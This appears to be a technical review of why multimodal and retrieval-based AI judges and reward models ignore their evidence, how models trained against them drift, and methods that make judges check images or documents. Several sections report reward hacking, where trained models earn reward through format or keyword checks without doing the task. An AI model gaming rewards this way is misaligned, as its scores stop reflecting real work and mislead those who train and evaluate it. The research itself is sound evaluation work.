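Preference training can't explain every judge that ignores its evidence. A prompted judge that was never trained on preference pairs may still reject "glaciers" as the answer to the question about Iceland, even though it matches the reference, because the judge learned something else in pretraining. Similarly, *Staying VIGILant* (2026) notes that multimodal models can produce plausible and sometimes correct answers from language patterns without relying on the image.

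The two causes lead to different errors. A reward model that has learned to penalise unrequested detail may reject the correct figure of 5,200 million likes when the answer contains an extra clause, but accept it when the clause is removed. A judge whose own estimate is much lower may reject the correct figure however the answer is worded.

Both causes can act together. If many of the false details in a dataset's rejected answers are implausible, such as a blue banana, the judge can predict the label from what it knows about bananas, without using the image. Preference training then rewards the judge for relying on that knowledge, and it may later reject a correct description of a banana that someone has painted blue.

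## What happens to a model trained against a judge that ignores evidence?

A model trained against a judge that ignores the evidence learns to use the wording that the judge scores highly, and training favors that wording equally strongly whatever the evidence contains. The formula for the best possible trained model shows this exactly. Experiments on real models are mostly consistent with the formula, but few of them isolate the judge as the cause.

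### How the judge changes the odds

Write π₀(a | q, e) for the probability that the starting model gives answer *a*, and π(a | q, e) for the same probability after training. Reinforcement learning against a judge usually maximises

average of s(q, e, a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π₀) over the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

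π*(a | q, e) = π₀(a | q, e) exp( s(q, e, a) / β ) / Z(q, e)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for s and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

For any two answers, Z cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp( (s₁ − s₂) / β )

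If the judge ignores the evidence, s₁ and s₂ depend only on the text, so the odds change by the same factor for every image.

Suppose a model looking at the TikTok chart gives the correct figure of 5,200 million 60% of the time and a fluent but wrong answer of 5.2 million the other 40%. The judge scores the wrong answer one point higher, and the penalty β is 0.5. The factor is exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, which raises the odds of the wrong answer from 0.67 to 4.93 and its probability from 40% to about 83%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, the probability would be 97%.

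Now redraw the chart so that 5.2 million is correct, and suppose the starting model again gives the correct answer 60% of the time.

| Chart | Chance of answering 5.2 million before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, where it is wrong | 40% | 83% |
| Redrawn, where it is right | 60% | 92% |

The trained model still uses the chart, since redrawing it multiplies the odds by 2.25 both before and after training. But the model now usually gives the same answer with either chart. Training against a judge that gave the correct answer an extra point would have raised that answer's probability to 92% with either chart.

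The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and treats each question separately. In a real network, all questions share the same weights, so training could also change how well the model reads images. A judge that ignores the evidence can still improve a model if answers with the wording the judge rewards are usually correct.

### Picking the best of many answers

Using the judge to select among a model's samples can do similar damage without changing the model. If the judge always prefers the fluent wrong answer, it picks that answer whenever it appears among the samples. If each sample has a 40% chance of containing that answer, the judge picks it 87% of the time with four samples and almost always with 64.

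Li and colleagues used their reward models to pick one of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B wrote to each question. Each cell shows the result for the standard reward model, then for the version that gave more weight to training pairs that are hard to judge from text.

| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet (general visual skills) | LLaVA-Bench (helpfulness) | MMHal-V (avoiding false descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
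| *No selection* | *43.4* | *73.3* | *3.26* |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

In three of the nine comparisons, the standard reward model chose answers that scored lower than those obtained without selection, though in one case by only 0.2 points. The reweighted version's choices scored higher than the standard model's in all nine and never scored below the no-selection answers.

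However, all three standard reward models improved the score for avoiding false descriptions, so a judge that relies on text shortcuts can still help. GPT-4o graded all the answers, and its tendency to favour informative ones may have affected the scores.

### Training without a separate judge

Developers can also train a model directly on preference pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the same formula, solved for the score:

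s(q, e, a) = β log( π(a | q, e) / π₀(a | q, e) ) + β log Z(q, e)

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, leaving only the probabilities of the two answers under the trained and starting models. Training therefore fits a reward model and the answering model at the same time, which is why researchers call a DPO model an *implicit reward model*. Its score for an answer is β times the log of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability. In the TikTok example, the odds rose by a factor of 7.39, and 0.5 × log(7.39) equals the one-point preference.

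A DPO model can exploit the same shortcuts as an ordinary reward model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't in the image.

Both versions may have learned little. Training with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding objectives that included a comparison between images raised it to 2.96, so the standard method had left a lot of room for improvement.

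Later results for ordinary DPO were better. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on the RLHF-V preference pairs. DPO lowered the share of MMHalBench answers with false descriptions from 51.0% to 37.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 18.1% to 11.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 22.3% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The method from *MDPO* did worse than ordinary DPO on this measure for all three models, though they ran it with its original settings, which may not have suited the new data.

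These results show that ordinary DPO can reduce false descriptions, but not that the models learned this from the images, because Li, Wang and colleagues did not train a version without the images. A model could also make fewer false claims by learning to write more cautiously.

### Correct rewards that don't require looking

Removing the images from training can make little difference to a model's scores even when the reward is correct. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems, using a program to score its final answers against the known ones. Training with the right images raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on four maths benchmarks from 50.9% to 53.5%. Training with blank images raised it to 53.2%, and with images from other problems to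 54.2%. The 3-billion-parameter model benefited more from the right images, rising from 39.7% to 44.7%, compared with 42.3% with blank ones.

The program graded the answers correctly but checked nothing else, so a model that guessed correctly from the question text got the same reward as one that read the diagram. The similar results in *MDPO* could also come from training examples that don't require the image.

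*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on geometry problems. Training with grey images recovered 52% of the normal gain for a 3-billion-parameter model and 78% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's gains nearly disappeared when the test images were also removed. It had therefore become better at answering questions with images, even though it saw only grey ones during this training.

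A model's benchmark score can also rise while its visual skill declines. In two long runs with real images, the smaller model's geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading the point's coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The larger model improved by 3.5 points on the same test after a shorter run, so this decline isn't inevitable.

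Ye and colleagues then built training problems that a model can't solve from the text alone. Each problem shows a plot of labelled points and asks a question such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" After 30 training steps, the larger model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots had risen by about 32 percentage points. Training on the same questions with grey images in place of the plots produced almost no gain.

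In another version, the model received the real images with captions that contained the answer. It earned nearly full reward in training but gained only 12 points on new plots without captions. The images and the reward were the same as before, so the captions must have reduced what the model learned about reading plots.

### Comparing rewards that check different things

The most direct test would train copies of one model against judges that differ only in how they use evidence, then measure how well each copy's answers fit the evidence. Such comparisons are hard to find. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses three rewards for deciding whether to answer or refuse a question about an image.

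The first reward scores only the form of the response and favours refusals. The second also checks for keywords from a reference answer. The third adds a check for visual evidence, but this too works by matching keywords. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how often the trained models earned reward without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. The table gives these rates in per cent for four sizes of Qwen3-VL, in billions of parameters.

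| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus reference keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus visual keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Checking against the reference reduced reward hacking at every size, but adding a reward for visual keywords increased it by 2 to 3 points. A model can earn that reward by mentioning objects whether or not they are in the image, which is easier than reading the image correctly.

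On chart questions, Yao and colleagues used a model that could see the image to check the visual evidence, and reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual checks help only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the two checks were on different tasks, and the model that checked the charts during training also did the final evaluation. Some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what that checker accepts.

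Another reward for chart questions scored only the format, so it ignored the image, the question and the correctness of the answer. During training, the reward rose by a factor of 4.7, but accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1.

*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) also compares rewards for training models that recognise emotions. A reward based on the similarity between numerical representations of text gave a better average result than rewards from language-model judges. The comparison measures only task performance, so it doesn't show whether the judges' use of evidence caused the difference.

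### When the judge rewards the wrong input

Some models take both audio and images, and a question can make clear which of the two should determine the answer. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied questions about sound, such as whether a cello is playing. They took pairs of clips with different answers, combined each clip's image with each clip's audio, and measured how much each input changed the model's preference between the two answers. If E_A is the average effect of swapping the audio and E_V that of swapping the image, their Shortcut Index is

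SI = |E_V| / ( |E_A| + |E_V| )

It should be 0 for questions about sound. It was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, a version trained further, partly with reinforcement learning. The image therefore mattered about as much as the audio, and the extra training did not fix this.

They then tried four rewards in which a judge scores the model's own description of the clip, in addition to the usual rewards for a correct answer and format.

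| Reward | What the judge does | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Graded description | Grades the description on an open scale | More influence from the image, no change for audio |
| Description gain | Answers the question from the description alone; the reward is how much the description helps | More influence from both, probably more so for the image |
| Description and answer | Also answers from the description alone; the reward combines its correctness with that of the model's answer | More influence from both, probably more so for the image |
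| Yes/no description | Hears the audio or sees the frames and decides whether the description is accurate and sufficient | Inconclusive, with fewer questions tested |

The first judge scored audio and visual descriptions separately, and the two scores had equal weight in the reward. But it awarded the visual score about three times as often, so in practice the reward favoured visual descriptions.

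The second and third judges had no access to the clip, so they could not tell whether a description was true. If a cello is visible and audible, a model can describe its sound from the picture alone, and the description will still lead the judge to the right answer. *Ground What You See* (2026) uses a similar check for images, rewarding a caption if a language model can answer the question from it. This reward favours captions that help answer the question, but those captions can still contain false details.

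The judges may not have caused the image's stronger influence, because reinforcement learning without any of them also increased the image's effect, about twice as much as it increased the audio's. In the runs with complete results, the Shortcut Index changed by at most about 0.02. The experiment is better evidence that these rewards fail to remove an existing shortcut than that they create one.

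Ma and Lin also considered a reward based on a swap test, which a response would pass only if replacing the audio reversed the model's preference between the two answers and replacing the image did not. They checked four responses to each of 179 prompts, and none of the 716 passed. The swaps came after the model had written its response, and by then its preference depended far more on that text than on the clip. For example, if the model has already written that it hears a cello, new audio hardly changes which answer it prefers.

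The training algorithm they used, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. This judge gave every response a reward of zero, which would leave the model nothing to learn from, so they did not train with it.

Training directly on the mixed clips worked much better. For questions about sound, the correct label always matched the audio, so the image no longer predicted it. On held-out test questions, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, and the model's answers followed the audio 13.7 percentage points more often when the audio and image conflicted. Another 8,274 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning left the index unchanged.

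## Which training methods make a judge use its evidence?

The training methods with the clearest results make wording less useful to the judge. Some give more weight to training pairs with misleading wording, and others build pairs whose wording reveals little about the correct judgment. Developers have also rewarded judges for working through the evidence in stages, and researchers have slowed a network's learning from its dominant input, but there is less proof that either method makes a judge use its evidence. All the judges in these experiments were open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

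### Giving more weight to misleading pairs

The reweighting method of Li and colleagues trains two copies of a reward model at the same time. One copy receives the images, and the other trains on the same pairs without them. For each pair, L is the Bradley-Terry loss of the full model and L_t is the loss of the text-only model. The method multiplies the full model's loss on that pair by the weight

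w = L_t / (L + L_t)

The method treats the weight w as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the full model can't lower its loss by changing w. The text-only copy trains on its ordinary loss, and developers discard it after training, so the finished judge takes no more compute to run.

The table covers the cases where each model is either right or wrong by 2 points. The last two columns give the factor that scales the pair's update to the full model. If m is the full model's margin, this factor is σ(−m) in ordinary training and w σ(−m) with the new weight.

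| Text-only model | Full model | Weight w | Ordinary update | Reweighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The biggest change is in the last row. In ordinary training, a pair that the wording-only model gets right but the full model gets wrong produces a large update, which can train the full model to use the shortcut. Reweighting nearly removes that update. A pair that both models get wrong keeps half of its update, so it now counts about nine times as much as a pair that only the full model gets wrong.

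A high text-only loss doesn't guarantee a high weight, because w also depends on the full model. This is useful when a pair has the wrong label. Both models will often have a high loss on such a pair, so its weight stays near 0.5 and the method doesn't emphasize it.

Li and colleagues also relate the weight to the information in the image. If both models' losses reached the entropies they estimate, the weight would be

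w = 1 / (2 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the verdict that the image removes. In the earlier example, the uncertainty was 0.8 bits without the evidence and 0.1 bits with it, so ρ is 0.875 and w is 0.89. An image that adds nothing gives a weight of 0.5, and an image that settles the verdict gives a weight of 1. In this idealised case, the weights differ by at most a factor of two. The larger differences in the table come from individual pairs during training.

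Reweighting raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, and the dependence on text shortcuts (SFD) fell in all six tests. Accuracy within datasets dropped slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, as one would expect when a model stops using cues that work within a dataset. The gain across datasets was 10.4 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 6.8 for the one with 4 billion, and 6.4 for the one with 2 billion.

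A gap of almost 12 points remains between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The method also needs some pairs that are hard to judge from text alone, and POVID has few. The text-only model got 0.5% of its test pairs wrong, and at that rate the whole training set would contain only about 80 such pairs.

The text-only copy can't detect shortcuts that involve the image either. In the earlier example, where a letter in the image matched one in the correct answer, the copy would do no better than chance. The method would then treat every pair as one that needs the image, even though the judge could ignore everything in the image except the letter. Li and colleagues suggest detecting other shortcuts with a different second model, such as one that sees only the background of an image, but they did not test this.

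### Changing one visual fact

Developers can also build training data in which the wording reveals less. Park and colleagues did this with the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset (PPJD), which has about 3,000 examples. They started from MMPR, an existing set of multimodal preference pairs, and made each example in four steps:

1. A strong model such as GPT-5 checks that the preferred answer matches the known answer to the question. An answer that is merely better than its rival doesn't qualify.
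2. The model lists three to six visual details that matter to the question but don't appear in its text, such as a colour or a count.
3. It rewrites the answer with a wrong visual detail, keeping the format, the length of explanation and the logic.
4. It writes another version that has both a wrong detail and faulty reasoning.

An automatic check discards rewritten answers that still reach the correct conclusion. The judge in training then scores all three answers. The correct order, from best to worst, is the original, the version with only a wrong detail, and the version with both errors. The reward is the share of the three possible pairs that the judge orders correctly, and a reply in the wrong format gets no reward.

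A judge could earn most of this reward without the image. If it always put the badly reasoned answer last and guessed between the other two, its average reward would be 0.83. But the remaining 0.17 still matters in training because the algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards. It takes five verdicts on the same example, subtracts the average reward from each verdict's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two verdicts earn 1 and three earn 2/3, the rescaled values are 1.22 and −0.82, the same as if the three worse verdicts had earned zero. Once the judge reliably spots bad reasoning, nearly all the training signal comes from the comparison that is meant to require the image.

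Perception-Judge, a trained version of Flex-Judge-VL-7B, prefers a correct answer to one with a wrong visual detail in 85.7% of comparisons, up from 76.6% before training. Most of the gain came from fewer response-anchoring errors, in which the judge sees the detail correctly but does not apply it. These errors fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of all comparisons, while errors from misreading the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%.

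The test answers contained the same kind of edit as the training answers, so the judge may also have learned to recognise edited text. Rerunning the comparisons without images would show how much this contributed.

Park and colleagues also compared types of training data on a general benchmark of human judgments, with 10,000 training examples in each case.

| Training of Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, ties excluded |
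|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary MMPR pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| PPJD, two answers at a time | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| PPJD, ranking all three answers | 0.476 | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference pairs provided 0.050 of the total gain of 0.072 in correlation. Replacing them with the new data added only 0.004, and the ranking reward added 0.018. The benchmark is a poor test of evidence use, since Zou and colleagues found that removing its images lowered GPT-4o's performance by only one percentage point. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the judge checks images more carefully, and the small gain from the visual edits doesn't show that they were nearly useless.

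### Building pairs around documents

In RAGferee, Coman and colleagues applied a similar idea to text. They took questions from MS MARCO, a large dataset that pairs each question with ten short passages, some of which contribute to the answer. Several families of open models answered the questions from retrieved text, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for relevance and factual support.

In Coman and colleagues' training pairs, the preferred answer had to be relevant and supported. The rejected answer was either irrelevant, or relevant but unsupported, as when a model answers from parametric knowledge. About a tenth of the pairs taught the judge when to prefer a refusal. The text in these pairs was often on the right subject but lacked a passage needed for the answer, so the judge couldn't decide by checking whether the text matched the question's topic. They also balanced how often each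 model's answers were preferred and rejected, which made it harder for the judge to succeed by recognising a model's style.

The four RAGferee models trained on a final set of 4,000 pairs and scored between 70.0% and 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The existing reward models in the comparison had trained on between 20,000 and 2.4 million pairs, but the best of them scored 59.7%. On average, the new models overtook all the earlier judges with only 1,000 pairs. More general preference data evidently doesn't make up for a lack of pairs whose label depends on a document.

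Versions trained without documents scored between 52.3% and 56.9%. On RAGferee's own test set, they scored between 51.4% and 55.2%, where guessing gives 50%. By contrast, a text-only model was right 99.5% of the time on POVID. The versions without documents may have scored lower partly because their training pairs were different, since Coman and colleagues also stopped using factual support to choose those pairs. DeepSeek-V3 provided all the labels, and the researchers did not measure how well these agreed with human judgments.

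### Comparing two images for the same answer

Park and colleagues change the answer and keep the image. Wang and colleagues do the reverse in MDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation. In addition to the usual comparison between two answers, it compares the true image e with a corrupted image e′ for the same preferred answer:

L_image = −log σ( s(q, e, a⁺) − s(q, e′, a⁺) )

Here s is the score implied by the change in the answer's probability, β log(π / π₀). Terms that depend only on the question and the image cancel in the ordinary loss, whereas in this loss the terms that cancel are those that depend only on the question and the answer. A model whose score is a function t(q, a) of the question and answer alone therefore gets a difference of zero and a loss of 0.69, even if its text shortcuts are useful elsewhere.

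A reward model could satisfy the loss by scoring every answer higher when the image is intact, without checking whether the answer is true, because a score that depends only on the image no longer cancels. The loss is also theoretically incomplete, because MDPO leaves out β log Z(q, e). This term in the full formula for the implied score cancels when two answers share an image, but not when two images share an answer.

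Using two answers and two images would close both gaps. Suppose the judge must prefer 5,200 million with the original TikTok chart and 5.2 million with the redrawn one. A judge that ignores the chart has the same margin m between the answers both times, so its total loss is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

This has a minimum of 1.39, when m is zero, so such a judge does best by having no preference. A score based on the chart alone doesn't help either, because it cancels within each comparison. Ma and Lin's mixed audio and images followed the same principle, and training on them more than halved their model's Shortcut Index. The difficulty is finding or making images that reverse the verdict.

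MDPO needs only a corrupted copy of the image. It also has an *anchor*, a term that discourages training from making the preferred answer less likely. Ordinary DPO can do this as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The table shows how each part affected Bunny-v1.0-3B on MMHalBench.

| Training | Score (0 to 6) | Answers with false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
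| With the anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| With the image comparison | 2.50 | 48% |
| With both | 2.96 | 42% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, but using both added 0.68 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Scores improved most on questions that assume something false about the image, rising from 1.50 with ordinary DPO to 4.17.

Among the types of corrupted image tried, a random crop of less than 20% of the original gave the best score, 2.96, while an unrelated image gave 2.81. An unrelated image is probably so easy to tell from the right one that a model learns little about details from it.

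Some of the improvement came with more cautious answers. On another benchmark, AMBER, the share of answers with false descriptions fell from 58.9% to 37.7%, but the answers also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images (67.4%, down from 74.1%). Later tests of the method on three other models were less favourable (see the previous section). All of these tests measured a model's own answers. A model trained this way is also an implicit reward model, but better answers don't prove that it would judge other models' answers more accurately.

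### Rewarding a staged judgment

A different approach makes the judge work through the evidence in writing. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge that compares two responses in five stages. The judge describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks those claims against its description, applies the grading criteria, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. The description comes first because models tend to attend less to an image as they write more text.

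The judge, also called MJ1, started as Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. It first learned to imitate written examples of staged reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning on a reward with three parts:

R = R_format + R_correct + R_consistency

The format part is worth up to 0.2. The other two parts are worth 1 each, one for preferring the right response and the other for giving the same verdict when the order of the responses is swapped.

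To test consistency, the training program swaps the two responses and switches the labels A and B in the judge's descriptions, claims and checks. It then deletes the judge's evaluation and scores, and the judge writes new ones. The judge earns the reward if it still prefers the same response, now under the other label. Before the researchers added this reward, the judge chose response A about twice as often as response B, although each was the right choice equally often. Afterwards, it chose them about equally often.

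This reward corrects a bias towards one position, but it can't detect a judge that ignores the image. A judge that always prefers the longer response passes every time, because changing the responses' positions doesn't change which one is longer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn the reward with coherent reasoning that has nothing to do with the image. They also note that the method needs training pairs that can't be judged from text alone.

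Swapping the image at that point might not help, because the judge's description of the old image would still be in the text. Text already written similarly left Ma and Lin's swap-based reward with nothing to measure.

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the trained judge scored 77.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The lead over Gemini is within the margin of error for 4,000 pairs, but the trained judge matches Gemini with only 3 billion active parameters.

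| Task | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 60.0 | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| Editing images | 59.5 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Mixed text and images | 57.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning about images | 57.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

In the first two tasks, the image is all or part of the response being judged, so these tasks barely test whether a judge can check an answer against separate evidence. The reasoning task is a closer test. MJ1 gained 19.1 points on it, but the gain could come from better use of the image, better reasoning, or familiarity with the kind of response that people prefer.

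The experiments that isolate parts of the method used the original model, before any training. Replacing a free comparison with the staged prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The second gain is about nine verdicts out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. The prompt alone therefore explains little of the final result, and the experiments can't show how much came from imitating the examples, from the reward for correct verdicts or from the consistency reward.

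Kumar and colleagues also replaced the images with grey squares or with images from other examples. Accuracy fell close to chance in both cases. Consistency was highest with the right images and lowest with the wrong ones, which they take as evidence that the consistency reward favours reasoning based on the image. Another plausible explanation is that a judge has no clear preference when the image contradicts both responses, so their order is more likely to sway it.

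The staged format also does not prevent response anchoring. The judge describes the image before it evaluates the answers, but both answers are already in its input and can influence the description. It also has only the initial view of the image, whereas a judge that calls tools can enlarge part of it.

### Slowing down the dominant input

The last group of methods changes how fast a network learns from each input, without changing the data. Networks tend to stop learning from one input once a different input has reduced the loss, and these methods try to counter that. An early example, on-the-fly gradient modulation, monitors how much each modality contributes during training and rescales the gradients of that modality's encoder accordingly. A variant adds random noise to help the network generalise.

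Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, adjust learning rates instead. Their networks have one encoder for each modality, and each encoder also makes a prediction of its own. After every pass through the data, MILES estimates what modality A adds to modality B:

u_A = (M_AB − M_B) / M_AB

M_AB is the accuracy of the combined prediction, and M_B is the accuracy of the prediction from B alone. If u_A and u_B differ by more than a threshold τ, MILES multiplies the learning rate of the more heavily used modality by a factor μ, such as 0.5, for the next pass.

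MILES was tested on recognising emotions from speech and a single video frame. An ordinary network scored 62.6% with both inputs, 58.2% from its audio encoder and 26.6% from its video encoder. By the formula, audio contributed 0.58 and video 0.07, a gap of about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, that gap would lead MILES to halve the audio encoder's learning rate. Networks trained with MILES scored 75.1% with both inputs, 59.9% from audio and 60.8% from video. Gradient modulation reached 63.9%, or 70.4% with added noise.

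The changing learning rates account for only part of the improvement, because MILES also trains each encoder on its own loss. On a task with spoken words and pictures, these extra losses alone raised the image encoder's score from 29.8% in the ordinary network to 57.7%. Adding the changing learning rates raised it to 75.1%.

Forcing equal use can also lower the combined accuracy. With a threshold of zero on the same task, the image encoder's accuracy rose to 77.5%, but the combined accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.7%. Slowing the dominant encoder to a hundredth of its normal rate lowered the combined accuracy to 86.7%.

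*AIM* (Shen, Chen and Zhang, 2025) explains part of this harm. An encoder's layers and parameters learn at different speeds, so slowing the whole encoder holds back parts that were already behind. AIM divides each encoder into four blocks and uses a learned mask to pick out the parameters in each block that have learned least. It trains these separately alongside the original block and intervenes more strongly at depths where the modalities are further apart. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound.

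| Training | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Each modality alone | 60.4 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary joint training | 58.6 | 30.4 |
| Gradient modulation with noise | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| AIM | 63.2 | 37.3 |

Gradient modulation helped the weaker modality at the expense of the stronger one, while AIM improved both.

These experiments used classifiers with separate encoders, and the methods would be hard to apply to a judge for two reasons. First, either modality can predict an emotion by itself, but an image alone can't show which of two answers is better. Suppose a judge is right on every pair, and that text alone predicts 85% of the verdicts and the image alone 50%. By the MILES formula, text contributes 0.50 and the image 0.15. This gap of 0.35 comes from the dataset, so MILES would keep intervening even though the judge makes no errors.

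Second, most multimodal judges have no separate part that handles only text. In Li and colleagues' reward models, the language model both reads the answer and compares it with the image. Lowering its learning rate would make it slower to learn the comparison as well as the shortcut. A developer would need a way to slow only the updates that strengthen the shortcut, which is closer to what reweighting does.

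### More sensitive, but also stable?

The methods act at different points in training, and only some need a model that works without the evidence.

| Method | What it changes | Needs predictions without the evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-aware reweighting | Weight of each pair in the loss | Yes, from a second model | Reward models |
| Perception-Judge | Training answers and reward | No | Judges that reason before scoring |
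| RAGferee | Training pairs | No | Mainly reward models |
| MDPO | Loss, with corrupted images | No | Models that answer questions |
| MJ1 | Format of the judgment and reward | No | A judge that reasons before scoring |
| MILES | Learning rate of each encoder | Yes, from each encoder | Small classifiers |
| AIM | Training of parameters within encoders | No | Small classifiers |

A developer could combine several of these methods. For example, they could reweight pairs that differ in only one visual fact so that any clues left by the editing count for less.

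A good judge must also keep its verdict when irrelevant evidence changes, but the training signals above don't directly reward this. MJ1's consistency reward covers only changes in the order of the responses. Perception-Judge learns from changes that should alter the ranking, and MDPO trains the model to give a lower score when the image is corrupted. Too much training on such changes could make the judge react to any change, even an irrelevant one.

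RAGferee comes closest to testing whether judges both use helpful documents and ignore unhelpful ones, and its results give some reason for concern. Its models responded strongly to whether a document contained the answer, but on RAG-RewardBench they did better without the documents, many of which may be unhelpful. With the documents, they scored 59.2% to 63.1%, while existing reward models scored 67.3% to 74.1%. That gap may exist because the benchmark rewards general preferences that RAGferee's models never learned, but this can't explain why the documents lowered their scores.

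A training set could address this by including both kinds of change. For the TikTok chart, it could contain the redrawn version, which reverses the label, and a recoloured one, which doesn't. For a document, the developer could replace the decisive passage in one copy and add an unrelated passage to another. A judge could then do well only by responding to the first kind of change and ignoring the second.

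## Can the scoring procedure itself make a judge check the evidence?

Changing the scoring procedure can make verdicts depend more on the evidence, but adding instructions to the prompt usually achieves little. Asking the model a narrower question or having a program make the final comparison gives stronger results. Such changes matter most to teams that grade with a commercial model, because they usually can't retrain it.

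### Instructions, examples and reasoning

*Judging Against the Reference* tested four alternative prompts on GPT-4o with swapped reference answers. The table shows the accuracy gap between original and swapped references, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

| Prompt | Random replacements | Plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grading prompt | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to judge only by the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
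| Given examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Asked to reason first | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The direct order closed about a third of the gap when the replacements were random but hardly any of it when they were plausible. Reasoning first nearly halved the gap with plausible replacements but widened it with random ones. Ordinary differences in wording also had a large effect. On SciQ with random replacements, a grading prompt from earlier research raised the gap from 48.7 points to 74.3.

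The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one case, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the two matched, but that the reference was wrong and the enemy should be Shere Khan. It then marked the answer incorrect.

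Cai and colleagues tested five prompts on ten multimodal judges that saw answers with persuasive explanations. The last column gives d', which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones and is calculated here from the average rejection rates.

| Prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No explanation shown* | *40.2%* | *22.5%* | *0.51* |
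| Explanation, standard prompt | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
| Told to judge conservatively | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
| Told to solve the question first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| Alerted to explanations | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 |
| Alerted to persuasion | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| Told to summarise first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 |

The conservative instruction worked best, but it mainly made judges stricter with every answer. The explanations had lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected by 16 points, and the instruction recovered 6 of those points. It also raised the share of right answers they rejected by 3 points. The effect varied widely between judges. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for right ones, while InternVL3.5-8B became slightly more lenient.

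Solving the question first can help a judge only if it solves the question correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the ten on these questions, rejected 37.4% of wrong answers when it solved the question first, up from 30.8%, and rejected right answers about as often as before. GPT-5.4 mini barely improved, from 13.4% to 14.8%. It had written the wrong answers itself, so it probably often arrived at them again.

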